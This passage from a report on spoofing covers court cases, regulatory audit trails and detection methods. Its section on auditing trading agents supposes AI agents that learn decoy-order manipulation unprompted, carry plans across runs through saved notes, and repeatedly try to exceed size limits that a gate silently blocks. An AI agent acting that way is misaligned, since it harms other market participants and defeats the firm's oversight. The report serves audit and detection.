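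All three appealed their fraud convictions, arguing that spoofing does not misrepresent an essential part of the bargain. A buyer of a gold future receives the contract as described, at the agreed price, so the other parties got "exactly what they paid for", as Bloomberg Law's *Former JPMorgan Traders’ Spoofing Convictions Affirmed on Appeal* (2025) reports. The appeals court that had ruled against Coscia rejected this argument in August 2025. In *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, Quinn Emanuel reads the decision as settling that spoofing is fraud under that court's law. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *United States v. Michael Nowak*, described the orders as deceptive, placed to push the price in a certain direction and intended to be cancelled. The court's jurisdiction includes Chicago and its futures exchange, so a defendant there now has more reason to contest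 the evidence of intent than to argue that spoofing is not fraud.

JPMorgan had settled two years before the first trial. The CFTC (2020) found hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in metals and US Treasury futures over at least eight years. Schoenberg and Robinson (2020) report in *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case* that 15 traders were involved. The bank admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay just over $920 million. According to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan pays $920 million to settle spoofing claims* (2020), this included a $436.4 million fine, $311.7 million in restitution to victims and more than $172 million in surrendered profits.

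The bank also accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a criminal case while a company meets agreed terms. Constantine Cannon (2020) adds that JPMorgan had failed to identify, investigate and stop the misconduct. The settlement shows the financial risk to a firm that overlooks such misconduct for eight years. No jury tested the order count, so we cannot tell from the settlement how much of the pattern a court would have accepted as spoofing.

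Andre Flotron, a former precious metals trader at the Swiss bank UBS, faced similar evidence in 2018. Prosecutors said he had placed large orders to help smaller ones trade on the other side of the book. They relied on his order records and former colleagues. His lawyers answered that he had entered genuine orders by hand and exposed them to the market. A Connecticut jury acquitted him.

The judge in Flotron's case had ruled that most of the charges should not be tried in Connecticut, which left a charge of conspiracy to commit commodities fraud. This made the case harder to prove in one respect, because the jury had to decide whether Flotron had agreed with someone else to commit fraud, as well as what he meant by his orders. The acquittal does not show which part of the evidence fell short, but the combination of trading data and colleagues' testimony that worked against the JPMorgan traders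 had failed against Flotron.

### Inferring intent when nobody wrote anything down

Regulators sometimes have only order data as evidence of spoofing. In October 2022 the FCA found that Diego Urra had manipulated the market in Italian government bond futures, partly together with two other traders. It apparently had no message or other direct evidence that contradicted his explanation. Leonard, Haas and Pegden (2024), in *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations*, examine how the FCA reached that finding. Two of them work for the consultancy Cornerstone Research and the third for Clifford Chance. Both firms advise clients under investigation, so they have a professional interest in a demanding standard of proof.

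The FCA described one episode, from 28 June 2016, that lasted about 12 seconds. Urra offered 90 lots on the Eurex exchange at €141.18, one tick better than the best offer. Part of the order traded immediately. About eight seconds later he entered a bid for 444 lots, two ticks below the best bid. Another participant immediately bought the rest of his 90 lots, and he cancelled the large bid before any of it traded.

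The FCA based its conclusion on eight features of the large orders. For each feature, the right-hand column gives an innocent explanation that an investigator would want to rule out.

| Feature of the large orders | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|
| Very large compared with other orders in the book | The trader had a large client position to hedge |
| Traded less often than other participants' orders of similar size | The trader was bidding further from the market |
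| Often exactly the same number of lots | The trading software had a default order size |
| Placed away from the best price | The trader was waiting for a better price |
| Usually displayed in full, while smaller orders were more often partly hidden | The trader wanted to attract a counterparty |
| Entered just before or after a smaller order on the other side | The trader was making a market |
| Cancelled soon after the smaller order traded | That trade removed the need for the large one |
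| The whole pattern recurred | The trader was repeating a legitimate strategy |

Like the indicators in the EU regulation, these features prove little individually. They help the FCA because an innocent explanation for one feature often fits badly with another. The FCA reasoned, for example, that someone hedging a large client position would probably not need exactly the same number of lots each time. Hiding the small orders while displaying the large ones is also odd if the trader wants both to fill, because displaying a large order is more likely to move the price against the trader than displaying a small one.

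Urra and the other two said they had been hedging risk from client orders, sometimes in advance, and testing the market to discover prices. The FCA rejected this, mainly because of the strength of the trading pattern. All three took the case to the Upper Tribunal, where the FCA must prove its findings afresh.

Leonard and colleagues accept that a regulator may infer intent from trading that has no apparent legitimate explanation. Their main complaint is about the sample. The FCA identified 129 abusive occasions over two months and described ten of them as a sample, but did not explain how it had picked either the 129 or the ten. The ten could be typical or just the ones that looked worst.

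How strongly a list of 129 episodes suggests a plan depends on how many orders the investigators searched. Suppose a trader entered 3,000 large orders in those two months while also trading frequently on the other side. If a small trade happened by chance just before 4% of the cancellations, the investigators would find about 120 suspicious episodes without any plan behind them. If the trader entered only 150 large orders and 129 fitted the pattern, chance would be a very poor explanation.

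Leonard and colleagues therefore want an investigator to define the sample and give proper weight to orders within it that do not fit the pattern. They also want the investigator to compare the trader's orders with the wider market, covering how long orders of that size usually last and how often other traders cancel them, and to check whether the trader's other strategies could have produced the same sequence. The figures in Coscia's trial met much of this standard. Redman's calculation covered 24,814 large orders and 6,782 small ones on his exchange, so the defence could not easily say that he had picked only the orders that looked bad.

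### Cases and figures from 2025 and 2026

Regulators still bring spoofing cases in several markets. In December 2025 the SEC settled with a California medical resident whose off-hours share trading through the accounts of friends and relatives had allegedly earned nearly $374,000 (Chmiel, *This Medical Resident's "Fast Trading" Strategy Just Cost Him Over $500K*, 2025). In May 2026 the New York trader Sidney Lebental agreed to pay the CFTC $200,000 and accepted a one-month trading ban over alleged spoofing in Treasury futures, without admitting or denying the allegations (Bloomberg Law, *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing*, 2026).

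The most informative recent case is that of Mingran Wang, a hedge fund founder who pleaded guilty to securities fraud in June 2026. In its parallel civil complaint, the SEC (2026) alleged that he made about $1.3 million between October 2021 and November 2024 by manipulating more than 150 American depositary receipts, which trade in the United States and represent shares in foreign companies.

The complaint describes Wang's trading in one of these securities, issued for the Japanese manufacturer Mabuchi Motor, over two days in January 2023. On the first morning, he entered and cancelled a series of sell orders for 100 shares each at mostly falling prices. In under half a minute, the best offer dropped from $7.38 to $7.04. He left a final sell order open and bought 4,400 shares through a different broker, in his wife's account, at about $6.87. This was the mid-price, so lowering the best offer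 also lowered what he paid. The next day he used buy orders to push the best bid from $6.65 up to $7.00 and sold all the shares at $7.15 or slightly more. He made about $1,270, and his trades made up the entire volume on both days.

Wang's deceptive orders were for 100 shares each and his genuine purchases totaled 4,400 shares, the reverse of Coscia's pattern of large cancelled orders and small completed ones. In such a thinly traded security, 100 shares were enough to set the best price, so an investigator learns more from how far each order moved the best bid or offer than from its size.

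The evidence of Wang's purpose was unusually direct. SEC lawyers quoted notes from his computer, written around the time the trading began, in which he planned to "push down ask-price" and then wait a few minutes to buy. In other notes, he discussed concealment and what he might say if questioned. During a search of his home in July 2025, he told investigators that he had tried to "walk the price up" to his advantage. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the criminal case involved more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, and Wang agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million and faced up to five years in prison. He also consented to a judgment in the SEC's case, with the amount of any civil penalty to be decided later.

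Exchanges discipline many more traders than prosecutors charge. CME Group cited spoofing 204 times between 2018 and 2024, more than any other type of violation, according to Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Notices Held Steady in 2024*. The median fine across all types of violation was $40,000.

Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025* reports that CME Group issued 127 disciplinary notices that year, up from 120 in 2024. Notices about disruptive practices, the category that includes spoofing, fell sharply, while recordkeeping violations rose. Total penalties were the second-lowest since 2018. The fall in disruptive-practice notices is weak evidence about how common spoofing is now, because it could mean that fewer people are spoofing, that CME Group's investigators concentrated on other violations, or that cases are taking longer to finish.

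### Which kinds of evidence proved decisive

The ranking below counts the cases in which each kind of evidence appears to have decided the question of intent. It involves some judgement, particularly for the guilty pleas, and covers only cases the authorities chose to bring. It omits the JPMorgan settlement because no one kind of evidence stands out in the public findings.

| Rank | Kind of evidence | Cases it helped to decide | Cases in which it fell short |
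|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A written plan, or instructions for a program | Coscia, Sarao, Wang | Thakkar |
| 2 | Testimony from somebody who worked with the trader | Coscia, the JPMorgan traders | Flotron, Thakkar |
| 3 | A pattern in the orders, without either of the above | Urra, in the FCA's own finding | None of these cases reached a jury on a pattern alone |
| 4 | The trader's own admission to investigators | Wang, alongside his notes | None |
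| 5 | Losses suffered by other traders | None | Coscia, where the court did not rely on them for intent |

Order patterns rank third as evidence, but all the successful cases needed them. Park's testimony about a decoy would have proved little if Coscia's large orders had traded as often as his small ones. Patterns rank below written plans because they can have innocent explanations, most of which a plan written before the trading would rule out.

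This is awkward for auditors of an agent that learned its tactics, because its owner may never have asked for decoy orders. The auditors would then have the agent's orders, which are the third-ranked evidence, and any records of how the firm designed and trained it.

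## Collecting the records

An auditor with no written plan to read and no former colleague to question depends on records, and no single organisation holds them all. An exchange sees every message on its own order book, including cancellations, but none on its rivals'. A broker sees its own clients' orders, including any it refused to pass on, but not the accounts those clients keep at other brokers. Mingran Wang used different brokers for his false sell orders and his purchases, so neither broker saw both. A regulator can demand records from everyone and join them, provided the records share an identifier, such as a customer number.

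Federal rules require American futures exchanges to record every customer order in their own markets, filled or not, with its terms, time of entry and an account identifier that can be traced to the owner (CustomsMobile, *Elements of an acceptable audit trail program*). According to Futures Fundamentals' *Preventing Market Abuse*, exchanges can examine all orders, changes, cancellations and trades as they happen, and all open positions at the end of each day. The CFTC receives daily reports of trades and related order information under a rule published on FindLaw, and it can ask who was behind each order.

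CME Group also requires a log on the customer's side of the connection. In a 2015 filing, it said this log must account for every electronic communication by the system that sends the orders. CME Group's *iLink 2.X*, which covers an older order-entry system, lists fields that include the account number, the trading firm and a flag for whether a person or a program submitted the message. According to CME Group's *Data Investigations*, the exchange's staff check that flag and receive reports on who owns and controls accounts. An auditor can tell from the flag that software sent an order, but not which software or why.

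### How a missing record hides one leg

Suppose a share trades at about $50.01, and a call option on it can be bought for $1.20 or sold for $1.19. Each option contract covers 100 shares. A trader uses false sell orders in the share to buy the calls more cheaply.

| Seconds | Event | In data on completed trades? | In the share exchange's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trader offers 40,000 shares at three prices | No | Yes |
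| 0.4 | Other sellers cut their prices, and the share's mid-price falls to $49.91 | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | Option market makers cut their selling price to $1.15 | No | No |
| 1.2 | Trader buys 500 calls at $1.15 | Yes | No |
| 1.5 | Trader cancels the offer of 40,000 shares | No | Yes |
| 9 | The share's mid-price returns to $50.01 | No | Yes |
| 10 | Trader sells the 500 calls at $1.19 | Yes | No |

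The trader makes $2,000. In the completed trades alone, this looks like a quick, lucky trade in options, with no sign of what moved the price. The share exchange sees only a large offer, placed and then withdrawn by a trader who gained nothing on its market. End-of-day positions do not help, because the trader holds no calls by the close. To detect the scheme, an investigator needs the orders from both markets and proof that they came from the same trader.

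### America's Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database that joins such records for American shares and listed options. Before it existed, investigators relied heavily on "blue sheets", which were standard requests to brokers. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). In the example above, they would show only the two option trades.

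The CAT records when a firm receives or creates an order, where it sends the order, and every later change, cancellation and trade. Each firm that handles the order gives it an identifier, and the system links these identifiers so an investigator can follow the order from the customer to the exchange. The SEC describes the CAT as the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets. The CAT doesn't cover futures, so if the trader in the example had taken the gain in a share index future, the payoff leg would be in the records of the futures exchange and the CFTC.

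The CAT uses a coded customer number to follow one customer across brokers. Since January 2026 the CAT no longer has to hold names, addresses or years of birth, so an investigator must ask the broker who a customer is. This makes it harder to connect people who act together. Wang and his wife, whose account he used, would have had different numbers, and the numbers would not have shown that they were married. The SEC also acknowledges that a foreign customer who gives different identity documents to different brokers may get several numbers. An auditor also cannot use a customer number to single out one agent, because the number identifies the firm that owns the agent, and one firm may run twenty.

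Regulators use the CAT to reconstruct events rather than to stop them. Firms report each day's activity by 8 a.m. the next day. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day after the trade, and the corrected, linked version by 8 a.m. on the sixth day.

The exchanges also don't have to keep the records indefinitely. Amendments that the SEC approved in early 2026 let them delete CAT data after three years, and option market makers' quotes after six months. Wang's January 2023 trades were more than three years old when he pleaded guilty. In the options example, an investigator who started a year after the trades could still find the trader's orders in the CAT, but perhaps not the market makers' reaction to them, which is the evidence that the false orders worked.

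Cost drove these cuts. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the initial 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. The SEC puts the 2026 budget at about $156 million. On 20 November 2026 it proposed taking direct control of the system and paying for it with money from Congress (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Exchanges and brokers would send the SEC substantially the same information as now, so the change would affect investigators less than those who pay for the CAT. The public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026).

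### Clocks that disagree

An investigator who wants to show that a trader cancelled large orders because a small one had filled must first show that the fill preceded the cancellations, which depends on the accuracy of the clocks. Brokers must keep theirs within 50 milliseconds of official American time and exchanges within 100 microseconds (a tenth of a millisecond), according to the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?* For manual orders, the limit is one second.

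A broker's timestamp can be 50 milliseconds wrong even if it has nine decimal places. The rule in the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the timestamp requirements for reporting information to the CAT?* requires firms to report billionths of a second if their systems record them.

In Michael Coscia's Brent trades, the first cancellation came only 23 milliseconds after the small order was filled. If two brokers had recorded these events and the clock that timed the fill ran 30 milliseconds fast, the fill would appear to come 7 milliseconds after the cancellations began, and would no longer look like the reason for them. Two brokers' clocks can differ by as much as 100 milliseconds without either breaking the rule, compared with only 0.2 milliseconds for two exchanges' clocks, so an investigator should use exchange timestamps wherever they exist.

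In 2016 Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, warned that with clock errors of 50 milliseconds, regulators could sequence only 8% of unrelated share trades, Markets Media reported. Events within one order are easier to sequence, because the system links them and a single clock may have timed several of them. The SEC's November 2026 proposal keeps the 50-millisecond limit for most clocks. It would also require firms to keep their synchronisation logs for at least three years, Legis1 reports. An investigator could use those logs to check how far a particular clock had drifted.

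### Order records and suspicion reports in Europe

The EU divides its records between two sets of technical standards. Under RTS 22, investment firms report completed transactions to regulators. Under RTS 24, trading venues keep data on the orders in their books and provide it to regulators on request. As with blue sheets, an investigator who uses only transaction reports misses cancelled orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, reviewed both standards in its *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025). ESMA decided not to propose changes and instead asked for evidence on how to combine the EU's separate reporting systems, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025).

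Under MiFID II, the EU's main package of trading rules, these records also carry algorithm identifiers. The firm enters one code for the program that made the investment decision, if a program made it, and another for the program that executed the trade. The two codes help an auditor see whether a strange pattern of orders came from the agent that chose the trade or from a routine program that split it into smaller orders. They do not identify a particular trained model unless the firm issues a new code every time it retrains. The EU also sets its own limits on clock errors, which are tighter for high-speed trading than for trades negotiated by voice.

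A suspicious transaction and order report contains the filer's judgement as well as data. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires trading venues, and firms that arrange or execute trades professionally, to notify their regulator without delay if they reasonably suspect manipulation or an attempt at it. The report identifies the orders or trades and explains the suspicion, and it can concern an order that never traded. But a firm may not see enough of the trading to suspect manipulation. The broker that handled Wang's purchases, for example, saw someone buy at the mid-price, which gives little reason for suspicion. An auditor should therefore treat a report as a lead, but treat the absence of one as only weak evidence that no manipulation took place.

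### Regulators' own AI tools

Regulators are starting to use AI on the information they collect. The CFTC's chairman said in October 2026 that his agency was building AI to police markets, according to Law360. In early December, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. Exposures, the amounts that firms stand to gain or lose when prices move, can show who would profit from a distorted price. Messages between traders may show why somebody placed an order. Neither use solves the problem in the options example, because no model can find a cancelled order in data that contains only completed trades.

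### What an auditor of an agent must add

Market records show what messages an agent sent to the exchange but not how it came to send them, so the auditor has to collect further records from the firm. The list below is a suggestion, not a requirement from any rulebook.

| Record | Question it answers | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model sent this order? | Confidence that later tests examine the model that traded |
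| Reward definition | What did training reward, and over what period? | The nominal horizon, and any sign that the agent earned reward just by moving the price |
| Training and selection history | Where did a tactic come from, and who knew about it when the firm chose this version? | The difference between a tactic the firm wanted and one it overlooked |
| Inputs at each decision | What information did the agent have when it placed or cancelled the order? | A way to check innocent explanations |
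| Prompts and memory | What did people tell the agent, and what did it keep from earlier runs? | Plans that continue from one run to the next |
| Rejected orders | What did the agent try to do? | Attempts that never reached the market |
| Positions held elsewhere by the same owner | Who gains if the price moves? | The payoff leg, if it is in another account or product |

The agent's inputs can settle cases that market records leave open. For example, the market maker who cancels 261 lots of oil after news of a pipeline explosion has a plausible explanation if the agent's log shows that the headline arrived five milliseconds before the cancellation, but not if it arrived afterwards. The firm should record when the agent received each input, not when it was published, and should use the same clock for inputs and orders. Exchange timestamps cannot replace this log because they show when a message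 reached the exchange, not which inputs the agent had received when it sent the message.

Firms are more likely to discard the selection history, since much of it concerns models they never used. Suppose a firm trains 50 versions of an agent, tries each for a month and deploys the most profitable. If three of them have learned to place large decoy orders and cancel them, and this pays well, the firm will probably choose one of the three, even though nobody asked for the tactic. From the records of the other 47, the auditor could see how much an agent could earn without it. The length of the trial also matters, because choosing by a month's profit may favour tactics that take more than a second to become profitable, even if the reward used in training covered only the next second.

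The version of a language-model agent can be hard to identify, because many firms rent the model from a supplier that may update it without changing its name. These firms should record the most specific version number the supplier offers, the settings, and all input and output text, including any reasoning, though its value as evidence of purpose is uncertain. They should keep the agent's saved notes with these records, because one plan can span several runs. If an agent buys at rising prices on Monday and leaves itself a note to sell on Tuesday, the log of either run would show only half of the plan.

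Rejected orders matter because a gate (a check that can reject an order before it reaches the market) can make an agent look better behaved than it is. Suppose an agent tries 400 times in a week to enter an order above the firm's size limit, and the gate blocks every attempt. None of these attempts will appear in the exchange's records. An auditor who relied on those records would conclude that the agent kept to the limit on its own, and might approve it for a desk with a higher limit.

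Records of positions held elsewhere will probably be the hardest to get, because the firm under audit may not control its owner's other accounts. The auditor needs every change in those positions during the day, since a closing balance would miss the ten-second options trade. The auditor also needs records of loans and collateral agreements, because EU supervisors may now consider gains from them.

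The firm itself keeps most of these records, so the auditor must also check whether anyone has altered them. Orders are the easiest to check because each one in the agent's log should match a message in the exchange's records. An exchange message with no matching order points to a gap in the log. The two sides may still disagree about access, as they have over order logs in Jane Street's appeal in India. Prompts, rewards and training histories usually have no outside copy. American futures exchanges must keep original order records in a numbered, unalterable form, and a firm could do the same for its agents' records. It could also compute a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and give the code to an outside party that evening.

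## Screening for orders placed to be cancelled

Once the records are complete, an auditor can search them for orders whose owner never wanted them to trade. The records are too large for anyone to read in full. Tuccella, Nadler and Şerban (2021), in *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model*, counted 300 million updates to a single bitcoin order book in about six months of data. A screen is a detector that reduces such a record to a list short enough for people to examine.

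### From messages to episodes

A London case shows how a screen works. On 18 March 2011, traders connected with Da Vinci Invest spoofed Admiral Group shares. Do (2023) reconstructs the trading second by second in *Machines in markets*, a thesis whose chapter on spoofing is joint work with Tālis Putniņš.

The auditor first rebuilds the order book as it stood just before each order by applying every earlier message in sequence. At 14:41:31, sellers were offering only 79 Admiral shares at the best price of 1,574 pence. The traders then offered 14,520 shares at that price, and another 17,500 three seconds later. Summary data would not have shown this difference in size. Tuccella and colleagues describe an earlier neural network that failed to detect spoofing because its only inputs were prices and traded volumes.

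The next step is to group orders into episodes. An episode covers everything a trader did on both sides of the book, from shortly before the first of their large orders on one side until the last of those orders is gone. The Admiral purchase is one episode, which ended at 14:42:48. Other traders' messages often come between the stages, as *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) points out, so the auditor should not expect the trader's messages to be consecutive.

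Screens should group orders by owner rather than by account. In an American case that Do describes, Joseph Taub and Elazar Shmalo used 36 accounts at nine or more brokers, moving the price with some accounts and trading at that price with others. Grouping also fails if the genuine order is in another market, which makes spoofing very hard to detect, according to *Cross-Market Spoofing* (Stenfors, Doraghi and colleagues, 2022).

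The auditor then measures each episode:

| Measure | The Admiral purchase |
|---|---|
| Size against depth (the quantity already in the book) | The first large order was 184 times the quantity on offer at the best price |
| Distance from the best price | None at first, then up to 2 pence as other sellers undercut the large orders |
| Lifetime | 77 seconds at most |
| Fills on the other side | The traders bought at 1,572 pence after 21 seconds, and at 1,573 pence soon afterwards |
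| Timing of cancellation | Cancellations began soon after the first purchase |

About four minutes after the purchase, the traders reversed the method. They used large bids to raise the price and sold at 1,576 pence.

An order behind the best price can still be filled, because a large incoming order can trade at several prices at once. CRA's *Layered Orders* (2022) found that this happened about once every 12 seconds in gold futures and accounted for 17% of trades. The chance of such a fill is smaller in markets with more orders in the book. An auditor should therefore estimate it from the history of the market in question instead of assuming that an order two ticks away was never meant to trade.

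Finally, the auditor compares these measures with the trader's normal behaviour and with similar traders. For a market maker, the useful comparison is between cancellations that follow a fill on the other side and cancellations at other times:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{cancel within 100 ms} \mid \text{fill on the other side})}{P(\text{cancel within 100 ms} \mid \text{no such fill})}$$

Suppose a market maker cancels 30% of its orders in any 100 milliseconds, and 33% in the 100 milliseconds after a fill on the other side. The lift is 1.1, so the fills hardly affect its cancellations. If another trader's figures are 4% and 92%, the lift is 23, and the fills appear to trigger the cancellations. The second trader deserves more attention, even though it cancels far less often most of the time.

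Similar traders are those who do the same kind of business in the same product at the same time of day. Michael Coscia's large orders stood out in such a comparison because so few lasted more than a second.

### Fixed rules and the order-to-trade ratio

The simplest detectors raise an alert when chosen measures pass set thresholds. For example, a rule might flag any order larger than half the quantity on its side of the book if the owner cancels it within a second of trading on the other side. Such a rule doesn't have to be trained on past cases, and a compliance officer can explain every alert it raises.

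The weakness of this screening is that its thresholds can miss suspicious orders. Tuccella and colleagues flagged a cancelled order if it was large compared with the volume at the 25 best price levels, close to the best price, and accompanied by a jump in volatility. In one run of trading in the cryptocurrency ether in March 2020, their rule caught four bids of 1,500 ether each but missed suspicious orders before and after them. The researchers had to mark the start and end of the run by hand.

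The order-to-trade ratio, an even cruder screen, divides the number of orders a trader enters by the number that trade. A high ratio is meant to flag spoofers, who enter many orders and trade few. This can fail badly. For each order that traded on the Intercontinental Exchange, Coscia entered roughly nine, counting large and small orders together. The cancellation rate his lawyers gave for high-frequency traders implies about 50 orders per trade, so the ratio would have made him look less suspicious than his honest competitors.

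The ratio also wrongly flags market makers. In *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of controls for trading agents, it did so in 22 of 100 sessions by a large market maker. The ratio can reveal an agent that floods an exchange with messages, but it is a poor test for spoofing because it combines orders the trader wanted filled with orders the trader didn't. Calculating separate fill rates for large and small orders uses the same data and would have exposed Coscia immediately.

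### Models trained on known cases

A trained model can learn from examples how much weight each measure deserves, and which combinations matter. Do collected spoofing cases that authorities brought between 2010 and 2020 and identified 14 characteristics that recur in them. Eight of these can be calculated from public market data, without knowing who placed each order:

- a burst of new orders on one side;
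- an unbalanced book;
- heavy cancellation on one side;
- a concentration of orders behind the best price;
- trades on the opposite side from the large orders;
- cancellations on the opposite side from the trades;
- an imbalance that keeps switching sides;
- cancellations that keep switching sides.

The cases supplied 151 examples of a product manipulated on a particular day and 1,282 examples of a product manipulated in a particular second. Do's study compared these with days and seconds without known manipulation, using logistic regression (which gives each measure a weight) and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees). In tests on examples held back from training, the measures could detect spoofing, more accurately by the second than by the day. Over a whole day, the most useful measures were the imbalance and how often it switched sides.

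The choice of measure matters. On the Chicago Board Options Exchange, trades opposed the imbalance in an average of 752 seconds a day on 15 manipulated product-days, compared with 90 on 388 other product-days. But the cancellation measure was lower on the manipulated days (0.38) than on the others (0.61), the opposite of what one would expect, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is probably because the measure records only the day's most lopsided moment of cancellation, and most days contain at least one lopsided moment. The count of opposing trades is also imperfect, because it will tend to rise on any busy day.

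Tuccella and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which reads order book updates in sequence and carries forward a summary of earlier ones. They wanted to warn investors while a spoof was still under way, so they gave the network ten seconds of data ending two seconds before the suspicious cancellation. Its accuracy averaged 75% across four samples. On average, it missed 16% of the manipulated sequences and raised false alerts on 35% of the others, with a false-alert rate of 68% in the worst sample. In three of the samples, only about 1.2% of sequences were manipulated. At that frequency and the average error rates, about 3% of alerts would be correct.

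A prediction counted as "correct" if it matched the label, and the researchers set the labels using three thresholds rather than court findings. The network therefore learned to predict when a fixed rule would raise an alert.

Other researchers insert artificial spoofing into real data. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, added false orders at several price levels to a day of trading in Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares. Their best model caught 95% of the spoofs, and 40% of its alerts were correct. For most of the other models they tried, between 6% and 24% of alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts depends on how many spoofs the researchers inserted, so it would be lower in a market where spoofing is rarer.

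Recorded traders also cannot react to orders inserted into the data afterwards, so the data lack the price response that a spoofer is trying to cause. For this reason, Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) trains its spoofing recogniser in a simulated market.

All of these shortcuts exist because real labels are scarce. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) observes that exchange order data do not come with spoofing marked, and Do obtained only 151 product-days from a decade of prosecutions. The known examples are also a biased sample, because investigators found many of them by looking for large cancelled orders opposite small trades. A model trained on them will be best at finding that pattern. Some labels are doubtful too, since the list of cases includes the one against Jitesh Thakkar, which collapsed.

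The supposedly clean examples are doubtful too, because nobody has checked most trading days. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) treats days that don't appear in any case as unverified rather than clean. This is safer because otherwise, when a model finds an undiscovered spoof, it is counted as a false positive.

Trained models can also be hard to explain. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) says that modern detectors give little insight into why they flagged an episode. An auditor can work around this by using the model only to choose which episodes to read, and relying on the orders themselves as evidence.

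### Models that estimate what an order could gain

A third approach estimates whether a manipulator could have profited from an order by moving the price, and needs no examples of spoofing. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* applies this approach to data on individual bitcoin orders from the American exchange Coinbase. The paper dates the data to December 2022 in one place and December 2024 in another, but its charts show bitcoin near $17,000, which fits 2022.

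The method starts with the recent flow of orders. Orders tend to arrive in bursts, so the study uses self-exciting processes, in which each arrival temporarily raises the expected rate of further arrivals. A common form is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta (t - t_i)},$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the expected rate at time $t$, $\mu$ the background rate, $t_i$ the times of earlier orders, $\alpha$ the boost from each one and $\beta$ the speed at which the boost fades. The study's versions also take account of each order's size and distance from the best price. A neural network uses them to predict how likely the mid-price is to rise or fall, and by how much.

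The researchers then imagine a trader who wants to get a better price on one side of the market by displaying a large order on the other. Put simply, the expected gain is

$$G = q\,\Delta - p\,Q\,L,$$

where $q$ is the quantity the trader really wants to trade, $\Delta$ the expected improvement in its price, $Q$ the size of the displayed order, $p$ the chance that it fills and $L$ the loss per unit if it does. Suppose a trader wants to sell one bitcoin, and a bid for 20 would raise the expected sale price by $3. If the bid has a 0.5% chance of filling, at a loss of $10 a coin, the expected loss is $1 and the gain is $2. With a 2% chance of filling, the expected loss is $4 and the scheme no longer pays. The detector flags an order if it is large and its estimated gain is positive.

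By this test, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. The figure is better read as a measure of how easily large orders could mislead this market than as an estimate of how many were spoofs. The test doesn't check whether the owner cancelled the order, and the data don't identify traders, so they can't show whether the same person traded on the other side. A sincere bid for 20 bitcoins moves the price by the same amount as an identical bid from a spoofer, so the figure could still have been 31% if every large order had been honest.

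The study describes its model as a first layer in a larger detection procedure, which seems right. An auditor could keep the flagged orders whose owner traded on the other side, then examine the cancellations. The approach is especially promising for agents that learn their own tactics, because a new tactic may not resemble any prosecuted case but still has to be profitable. However, the model's estimate covers only a short period, and the researchers leave spoofers with longer or multiple time horizons to future work.

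### Why most alerts are false

Spoofing is rare compared with ordinary trading, so even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a screen examines one million episodes, of which 0.1% are manipulative. If it catches 95% of these and raises false alerts on 1% of the rest, it will produce 950 true alerts and 9,990 false ones.

| | Manipulative | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000 | 999,000 |
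| Alerts | 950 | 9,990 |
| Episodes without an alert | 50 | 989,010 |

Only about 9% of the alerts are true. For half of them to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%. Checking all 10,940 alerts at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,800 hours, or roughly a working year.

Counting alerts per trader can make repeat manipulators much easier to find. Suppose the million episodes come from 1,000 traders with 1,000 episodes each, and five of these traders do all the manipulating. Each of the five would have nearly 200 alerts. If false alerts fell at random, everyone else would have about ten, and the five would be obvious. Surveillance staff do find traders this way. WatersTechnology's *Market Cops Dust for Fingerprints in Modern Spoofing Cases* reports that in 2011 an analyst at the Intercontinental Exchange's European venue noticed one trader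 in crude oil futures setting off hundreds of alerts a day.

But false alerts are rarely spread randomly across traders. Suppose instead that they all come from 50 market makers whose normal quoting triggers the rule. Each would also have about 200 alerts, so the auditor would have 55 equally suspicious traders, five of them manipulators. That is still only 9%, so counting alerts per trader leaves fewer cases to review but doesn't make each case any more likely to be manipulation.

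A human reviewer then has to separate the manipulators from the market makers. The reviewer might read 20 episodes for each of the 55 traders and look for news, hedges in other products, or a quoting pattern that continues whether or not the small order fills. This would take about 180 hours. If it clears 45 of the market makers and none of the manipulators, half of the remaining suspects are manipulators. The reviewer should pick the 20 episodes at random and record how, since Leonard and colleagues criticised the FCA for not explaining its sample.

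The 95% catch rate is harder to check. In the example, the 989,060 episodes that raised no alert include 50 manipulative ones, or about one in 20,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 989,060 at random would probably find no manipulation, even if the screen had missed twice as many cases. Any claim about how much real spoofing a screen catches therefore depends heavily on the labelled or artificial examples used to test it.

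### Thin markets

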